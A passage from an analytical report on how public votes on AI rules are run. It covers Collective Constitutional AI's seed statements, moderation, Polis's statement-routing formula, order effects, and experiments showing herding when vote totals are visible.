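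The published texts allow a partial check of this. The table shows what happened to the 21 seeds, based on comparing their wording with that of the 75 principles in the public's constitution.

| What happened to the seed | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It became a principle on its own | 4 | "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty." |
| It became a principle together with similar statements from participants | 5 | "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." |
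| It did not reach the final list | 12 | "The AI should be obedient to the user." |

Nine of the 75 principles therefore contain a seed, and five of those nine seeds came from Anthropic's constitution, which is a modest direct effect. The seeds didn't do unusually well, as 43 percent of them reached the final list and slightly under half of all statements scored above the cut-off.

The seeds matter more for the claim that the public's list and Anthropic's overlap by roughly 50 percent. If all five seeds from Anthropic's constitution count towards the overlap, leaving them out would reduce it to about 46 percent. Anthropic gives two examples of overlapping principles. One, on human rights, repeats almost word for word a seed based on the company's constitution. The other rejects misinformation and conspiracy theories, and another seed from the same source had already mentioned conspiracy theories.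 Participants could have voted these ideas down, so the examples show that the public accepted them, but they are poor evidence that the public would have come up with them.

It is harder to tell how much the seeds shaped other proposals. Huang and colleagues single out objectivity and balance as a distinctive public concern, but one of their seeds was a rule that the AI should balance both sides of controversial political issues. Participants then proposed several rules on the subject, including one about "both sides of the political spectrum". The seed may have prompted some of these, though many Americans would probably have raised political bias anyway.

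The seeds may also have influenced how general the proposals were. Most of the 75 principles, like the seeds, describe broad qualities such as honesty or friendliness, and few deal with a specific situation such as a student asking for an essay. The wiki experiment makes it plausible that participants copied the seeds. But moderators also removed statements about product features, which would have made the list more general whatever the seeds were.

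Researchers could learn more from the records of individual votes. Polis exports normally include the time of each vote and the text of rejected statements, so they should be able to check whether people who had read more seeds wrote proposals that more closely resembled the seeds. Even a clear correlation wouldn't prove that reading the seeds caused the resemblance, because the people who read the most seeds also arrived first and may have differed from the rest.

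The 30-vote rule makes the number of proposals on a topic hard to interpret. The page invited people to add a rule if they thought a good one was missing. Someone who had just agreed with a rule about honesty had no reason to propose another, so nearly everybody could have cared about a topic that drew few proposals.

### Why participants' statements get more agreement

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis votes, which Polis calls conversations. Nearly all had seed statements, with a median of 23, so the 21 in Collective Constitutional AI were fairly typical. In the median conversation, seeds made up 17.6 percent of the final pool of statements.

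Participants liked the opening seeds less than they liked each other's statements. Among statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author, a majority agreed with 70.1 percent of opening seeds and 84.2 percent of participants' statements. For statements that conveners added during voting, the figure was 81.6 percent, or 77.1 percent without one very large conversation that supplied half of them. People disagreed in 29.4 percent of their votes on opening seeds and 17.0 percent of their votes on participants' statements.

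One possible explanation is social pressure. After voting on a long run of popular statements, Dana may keep an unpopular idea to herself or reword it until most people can accept it. Gelauff raises this possibility but says the data can't separate it from differences in how conveners word their statements.

Conveners also have good reasons to write statements that many people will reject. Polis' *Seed Comments* recommends covering both sides of an issue, and a majority will rarely agree with both. If half of the seeds in opposing pairs won a majority, and all other seeds did as well as participants' statements, about 41 percent of seeds would have to belong to such pairs to explain the whole gap. That share is high but not far-fetched, since Huang and colleagues labelled eight of their 21 seeds, or 38 percent, as potentially controversial. None of those eight reached the final list, while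 nine of the other 13 did.

Moderation probably accounts for some of the gap too, because the figure for participants covers only approved statements and moderators tend to reject less popular ones. Rejected statements with at least ten votes drew 9.3 points less agreement than statements in the same conversation with the same number of votes. Polis also usually favours statements that people tend to agree with when it chooses what to show next, which may have affected the comparison. With this many ordinary explanations, the gap is weak evidence that people felt pressure to conform.

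### The author's automatic vote

When someone submits a statement, Polis records an "Agree" from that person without asking. This is usually correct, but people sometimes submit statements they oppose. Dana opposes the essay rule but might submit it to find out how many people support it.

Gelauff estimated how common this is by predicting authors' opinions from their other votes. For example, if people who want to ban phones in class also tend to support the essay rule, Dana's vote against the phone ban counts towards a prediction that she opposes the essay rule. The method combines such evidence from every earlier statement the author voted on, as long as at least 10 people voted on both that statement and the author's own. Gelauff could make a prediction for about half of participants' statements (6,980 of 14,105). In 18.5 percent of those cases, the author probably disagreed with their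 own statement, although Polis had recorded an "Agree".

The true share could be quite different, because nobody asked the authors their opinions. Some people write a statement because they disagree with their usual allies on that point, and the method would tend to mispredict their opinions. As a check, Gelauff also predicted authors' opinions of the next statement they voted on, and the predictions were only slightly more favourable for their own statements. Either a surprising number of authors don't support what they submit, or the predictions are rather noisy.

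One wrong vote matters only when a statement has few other votes. If 12 other people split evenly on the essay rule, counting Dana as "Agree" gives it 54 percent support, while her real vote would give it 46 percent. With 138 other voters, the difference is less than one point. The convener can delete authors' automatic votes before calculating the results. Asking authors for their real vote is better and takes one click.

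### Rejecting statements and approving them late

Polis offers two kinds of moderation. Under strict moderation, nobody else sees a new statement until a moderator approves it. Under permissive moderation, everyone can see it immediately, and moderators can remove it later. Gelauff found that about half of the conversations used each.

Permissive moderation gets new ideas to voters sooner but exposes them to spam and abuse. In *Moderation*, the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, recommends the strict setting for conveners who embed a conversation on their own website, where profanity could otherwise appear.

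Conveners often reject a large share of what people submit. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) reports that the New York City Mayor's Office admitted 244 of 464 ideas from the public in one survey, and the OECD admitted 231 of 534 in another. In the typical Polis conversation, moderators rejected 14 to 30 percent, depending on how many statements were open for voting. Collective Constitutional AI removed about 75 percent, which is unusually high.

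Some of those removals were based on what a chatbot could do in 2023. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution couldn't give a model the ability to report anything. An AI agent with email access can report a crime, so the same proposal would now raise a real question about how AI should behave. Conveners could instead let people vote on such rules and mark them as not yet feasible.

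Rejecting duplicates gives an advantage to whoever writes first. The Computational Democracy Project advises moderators who have accepted "We need better traffic management" to reject "Traffic management has been really bad". This saves voters time, but the first is a demand and the second is a complaint, and someone could agree with only one. When the earlier statement is a seed, the rule favours the convener's wording. Participants don't find out whether moderators rejected their statement, so they can't explain how it differed.

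A statement can also lose votes when conveners correct it. They can't edit statements in Polis, so to fix a typo they have to reject the original and submit a new version, which starts with no votes. Gelauff found signs that conveners do this. Of the statements they added during voting, 9.8 percent were nearly identical to an earlier statement from a participant, and only 0.2 percent to a later one.

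Delay is a bigger problem because most people visit only once. In Gelauff's data, the median conversation lasted 11 days, but the median first visit lasted about four minutes and only around 8.5 percent of participants came back.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 participants visit in the first two days, and a moderator approves Dana's essay rule on the third day. If 8.5 percent of the early visitors return, about 450 people can still see the rule. In conversations with large pools, the median participant voted on 15 percent of the available statements. At that rate, Dana's rule would get about 68 votes, compared with 150 if the moderator had approved it at the start. Nearly all of those 68 votes would come from people who arrived late, whose views may differ from those of people who arrived on the first day.

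The simplest remedy is to have moderators on duty when most people are voting. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* suggests another, which is to stop accepting proposals halfway through, for example after one week of two, and ask everyone to return and vote on the full set. This works only if people return. Polis can email those who leave an address, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Conversation Configuration* explains, but they are likely to be the keenest participants. A convener that pays participants can expect more of them to return. In the inkblot experiment, 81 percent came back about two weeks later.

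Admitting fewer statements would also give each one more votes. In the 48 of Gelauff's conversations with small pools of statements, the median participant voted on 93 percent of the available statements and cast 33 votes in the first visit, compared with 27 in conversations with large pools. But many of those pools stayed small because few of the participants' own statements were admitted.

### Ways to limit the influence of seeds

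The most direct solution is to ask people for proposals before they see anyone else's. In *Democratic classification of free-format survey responses with a network-based framework*, Kawamoto and Aoki (2020) describe a survey in which people write an answer and then mark which of a few other answers resemble it. They point out that the software can hide other people's answers until a participant has written their own.

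In a vote on AI rules, this would produce more duplicates and probably more confused proposals, as in the pilots for Collective Constitutional AI. Many people also have nothing to propose. Only about 16 percent of participants in Gelauff's data submitted a statement, so the convener should let people skip submitting one.

Examples from another subject, such as rules for a public library, could show people the format without suggesting any rules for AI. People might still copy how general the examples are, so the examples should include some specific rules. The convener could also invite each person to write one rule before voting and another after 30 votes. Comparing the two would show how people's proposals change after they read other people's, although some would change because people had already used their best idea.

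A convener that uses seeds can balance them. For a poll on the 2016 US presidential election, Kawamoto and Aoki chose six seeds typical of Hillary Clinton's supporters and six typical of Donald Trump's. Balancing is easy with two candidates, but views on AI rules seldom divide into two clear sides, so somebody has to decide what counts as the other side. Collective Constitutional AI included two seeds under which the AI should prioritise marginalised communities and correct historical injustices, and no seed that directly opposed them. One participant later proposed that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The participant may have been replying to the seeds, in which case the seeds had helped put the subject on the agenda.

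Adding more seeds makes each one less prominent but gives the convener a larger share of what people read. Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill used about 150 seeds in another vote on AI with over 1,000 Americans, who cast 77 votes each on average. The earliest participants could therefore have voted only on the convener's statements.

A convener can measure the effect of the seeds by splitting participants at random into groups that cannot see one another and giving different groups different seeds. If a rule about school essays emerges in every group, the seeds are probably not responsible, but they may well be if it emerges only where a seed mentioned schools. The groups have to be completely separate, because in a shared pool one person's seeds would influence everybody through that person's proposals. Each set of seeds also needs several groups, since two groups with identical seeds can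 still produce different proposals. Moderators then have several pools to manage, and the convener needs a final vote in which everyone considers the proposals from all the groups.

Removing the seeds from the results takes much less work. Kawamoto and Aoki did this after sorting the answers into groups. It keeps the convener's own words out of the final list, but it can't undo the seeds' influence on what participants wrote. It can also remove rules that the public wanted. If a seed already says that the AI should not be threatening, hardly anyone will propose the same rule, and moderators will probably reject it as a duplicate if someone does. Deleting the seed would then leave that rule off the list. The convener can avoid this by keeping the seeds, marking them as its own, and listing their results separately from those of participants' statements.

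## Choosing which statement each person sees next

A vote that stays open to new statements soon holds more of them than most people will read. The median participant in Gelauff's large Polis conversations got through 15 percent of the statements, which would be 30 in a pool of 200. The software selects those 30, and its rule for picking the next statement is called routing.

Even when participants can't see vote totals, Polis normally uses earlier votes to decide which statements later participants see. If the first two people who see the essay rule click "Pass / Unsure", the rule then comes up far less often, and many people who would have supported it never see it. Those two early votes affect the result, but this isn't herding because nobody has imitated anyone.

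The sequence can also cause order effects in how people judge the statements they do see.

### How Polis picks the next statement

Polis gives every statement a priority score and draws the next one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the draw. A statement's chance of coming next is its score divided by the total score of all the statements that the participant hasn't voted on yet. Gelauff took the formula for the score from the source code:

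p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

- *A* and *P* are the numbers of "Agree" and "Pass / Unsure" votes so far, and *S* is the number of all votes, including "Disagree".
- *a* and *p* estimate the shares of people who agree and who pass. The extra 1 and 2 start both estimates at one half and stop them from ever reaching 0 or 1.
- *E* is the statement's extremity. Polis draws a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. *E* is the distance from the centre of the map to an imaginary person whose only vote is an "Agree" on this statement. It is large when agreeing says a lot about which opinion group someone belongs to.
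- The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen.

Small and colleagues explain that the formula favours statements that might build consensus, statements that help to place people on the map, and new statements, so that people have a chance to notice them. It gives lower priority to statements on which people choose "pass", and squaring the product strengthens all these preferences.

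The table shows how much the first two votes matter when *E* is zero. For a new statement, the calculation is ½ × 1 × ½ × 9 = 2.25, which is about 5.1 when squared.

| Votes so far | p | a | Bonus for newness | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Two "Agree" | 1/4 | 3/4 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| One "Agree", one "Disagree" | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Two "Disagree" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
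| Two "Pass / Unsure" | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

If a participant had only three statements left, a new one would have about a 24 percent chance of coming next, one with two agreements about 75 percent, and one with two passes about 1 percent.

A pass reduces a statement's chance of being shown next more than a disagreement does, because it raises *p* as well as lowering *a*. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that passes suggest unclear wording, irrelevance or lack of focus, but adds that people may also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language. This is a concern for votes on AI rules. For example, "Companies should publish their system prompts" is clear and sensible to anyone who knows that a system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot, but everyone else will probably pass.

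A statement can recover from early passes. Suppose that in a pool of 100 statements, one starts with two passes, the other 99 score about 1 each, and each visitor votes on 30. About 7 of the next 100 visitors would see the passed statement, compared with about 30 for each of the others. If the next person to vote on it agreed, its score would rise to 1.0, while a third pass would cut it to 0.06.

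The gap in score between a statement everyone agrees with and one everyone disagrees with grows with the number of votes. If the two statements have the same extremity and no passes, their scores differ only through *a*. After ten votes, *a* is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second, a ratio of 11, which becomes 121 when squared. After thirty votes, the ratio is 31, which becomes 961.

Unanimous disagreement is rare, though. In Gelauff's data, 81.7 percent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. A more typical comparison is between a rule with 24 agreements and 6 disagreements and one with 12 agreements and 18 disagreements. If both have the same extremity, the first is about 3.7 times as likely to come up next. A divisive rule can make up for this with higher extremity (*E*), since raising *E* from 0 to 1 quadruples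 the score.

The scoring formula can make one statement a hundred times as likely to appear as another, so it won't spread votes evenly, although The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* gives that as the aim. *Semi Randomly* is right that any accepted statement might reach any participant at any time, because a score never falls to zero.

### What the weighting distorts

The formula mainly affects how many votes a statement gets. It doesn't change anyone's vote directly, and it doesn't take into account who the participant is, so it won't show teachers more rules about schools. If every statement got plenty of votes, and early and late voters held the same opinions, the measured support would be about right even though some statements were shown more often than others.

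However, some statements don't get many votes, often because they were unlucky at the start. Suppose 60 percent of participants would agree with the essay rule and the rest would disagree. There is a 36 percent chance that the first two voters both agree, which gives the rule a score of 15.8, and a 16 percent chance that both disagree, which gives it 1.8. Luck alone can make the same rule about nine times as likely to come up. After a lucky start, further votes arrive quickly and correct the misleading 100 percent agreement, but after an unlucky start the correction comes slowly, and voting may close first.

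This error tends to make support look lower than it is. In an extreme case, the software would drop every rule whose first two voters both disagreed with it, and collect hundreds of votes on the rest. About 16 percent of the time, the essay rule would finish at 0 percent. Otherwise it would finish near 60 percent, so its average result would be about 50 percent. Polis never drops a rule altogether, so its actual error is smaller.

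The bonus for newness helps late statements only briefly. Gelauff calculates that a new statement scores about ten times as much as one with 20 evenly divided votes. That advantage is gone by the time the new statement has 20 votes, when its measured support can still easily be 20 points off. Small and colleagues acknowledge that even with routing, statements from early participants get a disproportionate share of the votes.

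Routing also affects who votes on a statement, because some people stay much longer than others. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer on their first visit, while a tenth cast 136 or more. People who leave after six votes will mostly have seen high-scoring statements. A low-scoring rule therefore gets more of its votes from people who stay longer, and people willing to judge 136 rules for AI probably have stronger feelings about AI than most.

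Finally, the weighting may affect how people judge a rule by changing what they read before it. Participants are likely to read several popular rules in a row before they reach a disputed one, which could then look worse. Agreeing with those popular rules could also get people used to clicking "Agree". Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, cite evidence that people give identical answers to consecutive questions more often in a long questionnaire than in a short one.

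Conveners can also add to the context themselves. Polis lets them include statements about the participants, such as "I am a teacher", and gives these a fixed score of 49, nearly ten times that of a new statement, so most people will see them early. Someone who has just agreed that they are a teacher may well judge the essay rule as a teacher, when they might otherwise have thought of their own children.

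### When Polis showed statements evenly

Polis hasn't always used these weights. Every statement had the same chance of coming next until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026, because a bug switched the weights off. Conveners who used the main version of Polis during the second period got roughly even routing, regardless of the documentation. Conveners who run their own copy may have had weighted or even routing, depending on the version they installed.

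In 2015, Taiwan used Polis to consult taxi drivers, Uber drivers and the public on how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements, of which 98 remained after moderation. Small and colleagues recall advising moderators at the time to admit fewer statements, because the software could not make better use of people's attention.

The designers of Polis never assigned conversations to weighted or even routing at random, but the two switches created a natural experiment because a conversation's routing depended on its date. Gelauff suggests using the switches to investigate why voters agree less often with the convener's opening seed statements than with participants' statements. If the weighting is responsible, the gap should be smaller in conversations with even routing. The same comparison could show how much the weighting concentrates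 votes on a few statements.

Nobody has fully analysed this experiment yet. Researchers would first have to establish which routing each conversation used, but the exported data doesn't record what participants saw. Conversations from different years also differ in their topics and participants, so a convincing comparison would need many of them. Conversations that were open when the bug appeared would be better evidence, because each would have the same convener and topic under both kinds of routing. But most conversations are short, so there can't be many of these.

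Huang and colleagues do not say how the modified Polis in Collective Constitutional AI chose which statement to show next. It most likely used the weights, because the experiment ran in 2023, when the standard version used them, and the only change to the voting that the paper reports is the 30-vote requirement.

If so, exposure was less even than the averages suggest. Under the instructions, participants could finish after 40 votes, about 15 percent of the 275 statements. With the weights, a popular seed statement, such as the one against threats and aggression, would have come up more often than a disputed one, such as putting the common good above individual rights.

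Researchers should be able to use the published votes to check whether routing was even or weighted. Two statements that entered the pool at the same time would have received similar numbers of votes under even routing, whereas the more popular one would usually have received clearly more under weighted routing.

### Whether order changes people's answers

Suppose five people vote on two rules for what a chatbot should do when it refuses a request: "Explain the refusal" and "Suggest an alternative". All five find both rules acceptable, but two prefer the explanation and three prefer the alternative.

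*Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models people who judge each new option against the best one they have seen so far, called the anchor. A person approves an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything before it. The table applies this model to the five voters and follows the structure of the paper's example.

| What people see first | Approvals for "Explain the refusal" | Approvals for "Suggest an alternative" |
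|---|---|---|
| Each person's own favourite | 2 | 3 |
| "Explain the refusal", for everyone | 5 | 3 |
| "Suggest an alternative", for everyone | 2 | 5 |

In the second row, everyone approves the explanation because they find it acceptable and have nothing to compare it with. The two people who prefer it then reject the alternative, while the other three approve both. The explanation wins by 5 votes to 3, although most people prefer the alternative and nobody has changed their mind.

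Changing how the votes are counted doesn't solve this. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that every rule for picking winners from such approvals is vulnerable to the order for some set of preferences, unless it ignores the votes and always picks the same winner. They also show that, for voting rules that meet two basic conditions, an organiser who knows nothing about people's preferences can't safely exploit the order, but even limited knowledge can be enough. A convener who can watch the results come in has that kind of knowledge, and Polis lets conveners put their seed statements first.

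Random order helps a lot when many people vote. If each of the five voters is equally likely to see either rule first, the majority's favourite wins half the time, ties 31 percent of the time and loses 19 percent of the time. With 1,000 voters split in the same proportions, the favourite would get about 800 approvals and its rival about 700, and the rival would almost never come out ahead by chance.

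Fioravanti and Terzopoulou object that randomising may look less transparent or legitimate, and that a procedure may need to be robust every time, not just on average. Explaining the method mostly answers the first objection, and a fixed order that the convener chose is not much easier to defend. The second objection is serious for a committee of five, but in a public vote with a thousand participants, each result will be very close to the average.

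The model also exaggerates the effect for votes like these. Someone who read 40 acceptable rules in random order, and approved only those better than all the earlier ones, would approve about four. In Gelauff's data, the median participant agreed with about 61 percent of the statements they voted on, or about 25 out of 40, so most people don't reject a rule just because they have seen a better one. A much weaker version of the effect is plausible. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite a study in which evaluators gave candidates lower ratings when the other candidates they saw were stronger. If one voter in 20 rejected any rule that came after a better one, a rule that always did so would lose about five percentage points of approval, which could be enough to drop it below a cut-off.

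Some evidence suggests that question order matters little. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, studied Smartvote, a Swiss website where people answer up to 75 questions and get a list of the candidates who match them best. They estimated how far a dishonest operator or question writer could raise a party's or candidate's share of the top recommendations. Reordering the questions could raise it by up to 6 percent, while choosing the questions to suit a party could raise it by 261 percent. A party with 10 percent of the top recommendations could thus rise to 10.6 percent if the questions were reordered, and to about 36 percent if they were chosen to suit it.

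The contrast suggests that a convener should worry more about which statements enter the pool than about their order. But the 6 percent figure is probably too narrow a measure. Berdoz and colleagues calculated their estimates from answers people had already given, so those estimates are unlikely to capture people who would have answered differently if the statements had come in another order.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict people's answers to some survey questions from their answers to others. They found that accounting for question order can improve the predictions, so the answers depended somewhat on the order. None of this research measured order effects in a vote on AI rules. The effects are probably small for most statements, but the evidence for that is fairly thin, and randomising the order takes little effort.

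### What fairer routing costs

Every way of evening out exposure takes votes that the convener could have used for something else. The table compares the options for 1,000 people who each give 30 answers about a pool of 200 statements, or 30,000 answers in total.

| Method | What each statement gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Polis's weighted order | More votes if it is popular, divisive or new | Statements with a bad start may get very few votes |
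| Even random order | About 150 votes | Unclear and hopeless statements take as many votes as close contests |
| At least 100 showings each, then weighted order | 100 showings, plus a share of the remaining 10,000 | Two-thirds of the answers go on the minimum |
| Random pairs | About 300 appearances | The answers show only which statement people prefer |
| A random set of 30 for each person | About 150 votes | New statements have to wait for the next round |

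The simplest method is to choose each statement at random, with equal probability. Almost every statement would get between 120 and 180 votes, enough to measure support to within about 8 percentage points. This works only for statements that are in the pool from the start. A statement added after half the participants have left would get about 75 votes, and the software would not show it more often to make up the difference.

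A convener may want the final list of statements to represent people fairly, so that any sufficiently large group that agrees on something finds at least one of its statements there. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) proves that guaranteeing this takes an impractical number of votes if the software ignores earlier votes when it chooses what to show. Software that shows people statements that look promising based on earlier votes can do it with far fewer.

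One reason to use earlier votes when choosing statements is that the convener has to know which statements the same people support. With even routing and 30 answers each, about 150 people would vote on any one statement, but only about 22 would vote on both statements in a given pair, and about three on all the statements in a given trio. The drawback of using earlier votes is that early participants influence what later ones see. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find statements for every group. Even routing is good enough for a convener who only wants to know how much support each of 200 rules has.

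One compromise is to set a minimum number of showings. The software shows every statement to, say, 100 people in random order before using earlier votes to choose what people see, so a few early passes can no longer keep a rule from being shown. The minimum should count showings rather than votes, because otherwise the software would keep offering a statement that people skip.

The minimum number of votes per statement limits how many statements the convener can admit. In Collective Constitutional AI, a minimum of 100 for each of the 275 statements would have used 27,500 of the 38,252 votes. Admitting all 1,127 submissions without moderation would have required 112,700 votes, nearly three times as many as people cast. Dividing the votes cast evenly among all the submissions would have given each 34, enough to measure support only to within about 17 percentage points. Moderation lets moderators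 decide which rules people vote on, but without it every rule may get too few votes to measure its support well.

If the software gives a late statement its 100 showings as quickly as possible, they may all go to people who visit on the same evening. Spreading them over several days would produce a better mix of voters, provided the vote stays open long enough.

Random pairs, as in All Our Ideas, suit a pool of statements that nearly everyone likes. Small and colleagues regard All Our Ideas as better than Polis at ranking such ideas by priority. Most rules in Collective Constitutional AI were popular, so pairs could have shown which ones people cared about most. Each answer also covers two statements, although reading two takes longer. But 200 statements form 19,900 pairs, so any given pair would come up only once or twice, and the convener would need a statistical model to turn the answers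 into a ranking. Someone who dislikes both rules still has to choose one, so a high rank doesn't prove that people want the rule. Every answer also compares a rule with another, and random pairing only ensures that the other rule isn't always the same.

Short sets rely on people's willingness to finish what they start. Gelauff found that people voted more in conversations with small pools. About a third of participants in those conversations finished the whole set, and the median first visit took no longer than in large pools. Gelauff suggests that an achievable goal encourages people to finish.

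Another of Gelauff's results fits this idea less well. Across all the conversations, those with 10 percent more statements had about 2 percent more votes per person. At that rate, doubling the pool would raise votes per person by about 14 percent and cut votes per statement by about 43 percent. It is therefore uncertain whether short sets make people vote more, but large pools clearly leave each statement with fewer votes.

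A convener can offer each person a short set of statements even when the pool is large. The software can draw 30 statements at random for each person, favouring those it has shown least, and display how many remain. This keeps exposure even and lets everyone know when they will finish. Survey researchers have long given different people different subsets of a questionnaire. The main drawback is that new statements reach voters more slowly, because a set can include only statements that already exist. If the convener admits new ones in a daily batch, for example, a proposal could wait a day for its first vote.

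Zhang and colleagues choose the questions that reveal most about a person, then predict the answers to the rest. In simulations and in a survey experiment on Facebook, their method predicted the missing answers better than simpler ways of choosing questions. However, it needs many earlier answers to every question, which a newly written rule doesn't have. The simplest version asks everyone the questions in the same order, so any order effect would push all the answers in the same direction.

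Another option is to let participants choose which statements to read, as Agora, a platform similar to Polis, does. Participants' own preferences then determine what they see, rather than the software, and they may open only the rules with catchy wording or on topics they already care about.

Whichever method a convener uses, the software should record every statement it shows, to whom and when, and the statement's chance of being picked. Gelauff recommends that platforms keep such records. An analyst could then give more weight to votes from people who were unlikely to see a statement, which would partly correct for overrepresentation of the most persistent voters. But weighting can't supply the missing opinions on a rule that only 12 people saw.

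## Deciding whether to show vote counts

After the software picks the essay rule for Dana, the convener has to decide whether to show vote counts beside it. The page could show the rule alone or add that 80 percent of the first 200 voters agreed. Some tools show totals by default, including the forum software Discourse, which lets users see a poll's results before they vote (Discourse, *Creating and managing polls*).

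### What people do when they see a total

Dana could respond to the 80 percent by changing her answer, voting on a rule she would have skipped, or skipping one she would have voted against. She could also decide that the total looks wrong and vote to correct it.

Suppose 100 people see the essay rule without a vote total, and 45 agree, 30 disagree and 25 pass. The table shows how each response to a visible total would affect these numbers on its own.

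| What the total leads people to do | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Support among those who take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 30 | 25 | 60% |
| Six people switch from "Disagree" to "Agree" | 51 | 24 | 25 | 68% |
| Ten people who would have passed vote "Agree" | 55 | 30 | 15 | 65% |
| Ten people who would have voted "Disagree" pass | 45 | 20 | 35 | 69% |
| Eight people who would have passed vote "Disagree" to lower the total | 45 | 38 | 17 | 54% |

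Six people changing their answers and ten opponents not voting produce almost the same result, so a convener can't tell from the final percentage which happened. Responses to the displayed total can also cancel out. If six people switched to "Agree" and eight others voted "Disagree" as a correction, support would be 61 percent. Showing the total would have changed 14 votes in 100 but moved the result by only one point.

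People who try to correct a visible result can distort it more on a rating scale. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis, 2025) mentions that people may exaggerate their ratings to pull a visible average towards their own opinion. Suppose nine people have rated a rule on a scale from −10 to 10, with an average of 6, and Dana thinks it deserves a 3. Her honest rating would lower the average to 5.7, but a −10 would lower it to 4.4.

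### One early vote on a news site

The best-known experiment on visible vote totals ran for five months on a news site similar to Reddit. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to start with an extra up-vote, an extra down-vote or neither. About 6 percent got an extra vote, with 4,049 up-voted and 1,942 down-voted, according to NoCamels' *New study shows that online decision making is easily manipulated* (2013). Random assignment matters because a comment with a high score on an ordinary site may simply be good.

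The next person to view a comment was 32 percent more likely to up-vote it if it started with a planted up-vote. These comments also finished with ratings 25 percent higher on average, and they were 30 percent more likely than untouched comments to reach a score of 10 or more.

The planted down-votes made viewers more likely to down-vote, but increased up-votes even more. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out in the final ratings. A convener who looked only at final ratings would wrongly conclude that down-votes have no influence on how people vote.

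Planted votes of both kinds also drew more people into voting, so an up-vote may have attracted generous voters without changing anyone's opinion. The researchers could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly and knew when someone had seen a comment without voting. They found little sign that the planted votes attracted a different type of voter, but the share of up-votes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect. "Opinion" may be a little strong, since someone can up-vote a comment to go along with others without thinking any better of it.

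The effect varied by topic. According to MIT News, up-votes led to herding in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. Rules for AI could belong under either politics or IT, so this list is little help in predicting whether up-votes would lead to herding there. Some topics may also have shown no effect because they had too few comments, since only about 4,000 up-voted comments were spread over the seven topics.

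Users of the site could mark one another as friends or enemies, and these relationships mattered too. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, suggested to MIT News that friends had corrected the negative scores. Participants in a vote on AI rules are usually strangers, and a proposal has no visible author. If friends made most of the corrections on the site, an unlucky early "Disagree" on a proposed rule might go uncorrected.

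### Why the percentages don't carry over to AI rules

The effect of a 32 percent increase depends on the starting figure. The planted vote would raise the share of viewers who up-vote a comment from 5 percent to 6.6 percent, or from 50 percent to 66 percent. A 32 percent increase is impossible for a rule that 80 percent of people already support, because it would take support to 106 percent. Most rules in Collective Constitutional AI were popular, so the figure can't apply to them as it stands.

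The news site was probably much closer to the 5 percent case. Its users viewed the comments over 10 million times, or roughly 100 times each, but the mean rating was 1.9, according to Aral's 2014 article in MIT Sloan Management Review. Ratings are up-votes minus down-votes, so the average comment received more than 1.9 votes, but nearly all views must have ended without a vote. If untouched comments also averaged about 1.9, the 25 percent increase in final ratings comes to about half a vote per comment.

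Voting on a news site is optional, and a small nudge such as a visible vote count may be enough to get a reader to vote instead of scrolling past. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants had to vote on 40 rules to finish, so showing vote counts could do less to increase participation, though it could still change a "Pass" to an "Agree".

The experiment also tested a much weaker signal, comparing comments with one planted vote to comments with none. Seeing that 160 of 200 voters agree with a rule might have a much larger effect. But people may have firmer opinions about whether a chatbot should refuse to write essays than about how to vote on a stranger's comment, which could make them harder to sway. Nobody can say which difference matters more without running the experiment on AI rules.

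The direction of the risk does carry over to public votes on rules for AI. Early agreement can lead to more agreement even when it arose by chance, and a correction can't be relied on to undo it.

### Reddit, where down-votes stuck

Glenski and Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014 (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, 2016). Every two minutes, a program picked a new post or comment and randomly gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, after a delay of up to an hour. The program recorded the final score four days later. The researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing the groups.

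| | Muchnik and colleagues: comments | Glenski and Weninger: posts | Glenski and Weninger: comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Effect of an up-vote on the average final score | +25% | +11.0% | No reliable change |
| Effect of a down-vote on the average final score | Roughly none | −5.2% | −37.4% |
| Are items with higher scores easier to find? | No | Yes | Yes |

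An up-vote helped posts on Reddit but did little for the average comment, and a down-vote did lasting harm to both. The average scores warrant some caution because a few hugely popular items dominate them, but the main results held when Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1 percent of items.

The last row of the table may explain why nobody corrected the down-votes on Reddit. The earlier news site did not rank comments by score, so a comment with a negative score stayed where people could see it and up-vote it. Reddit moves such a comment down the page and by default shows only the top 200 comments in a thread, so the people who might have corrected the score may never have seen it. Watts's explanation would also fit, since Reddit users rarely know one another. In more than 99.9 percent of cases, someone who replied to a comment had never replied to its author before.

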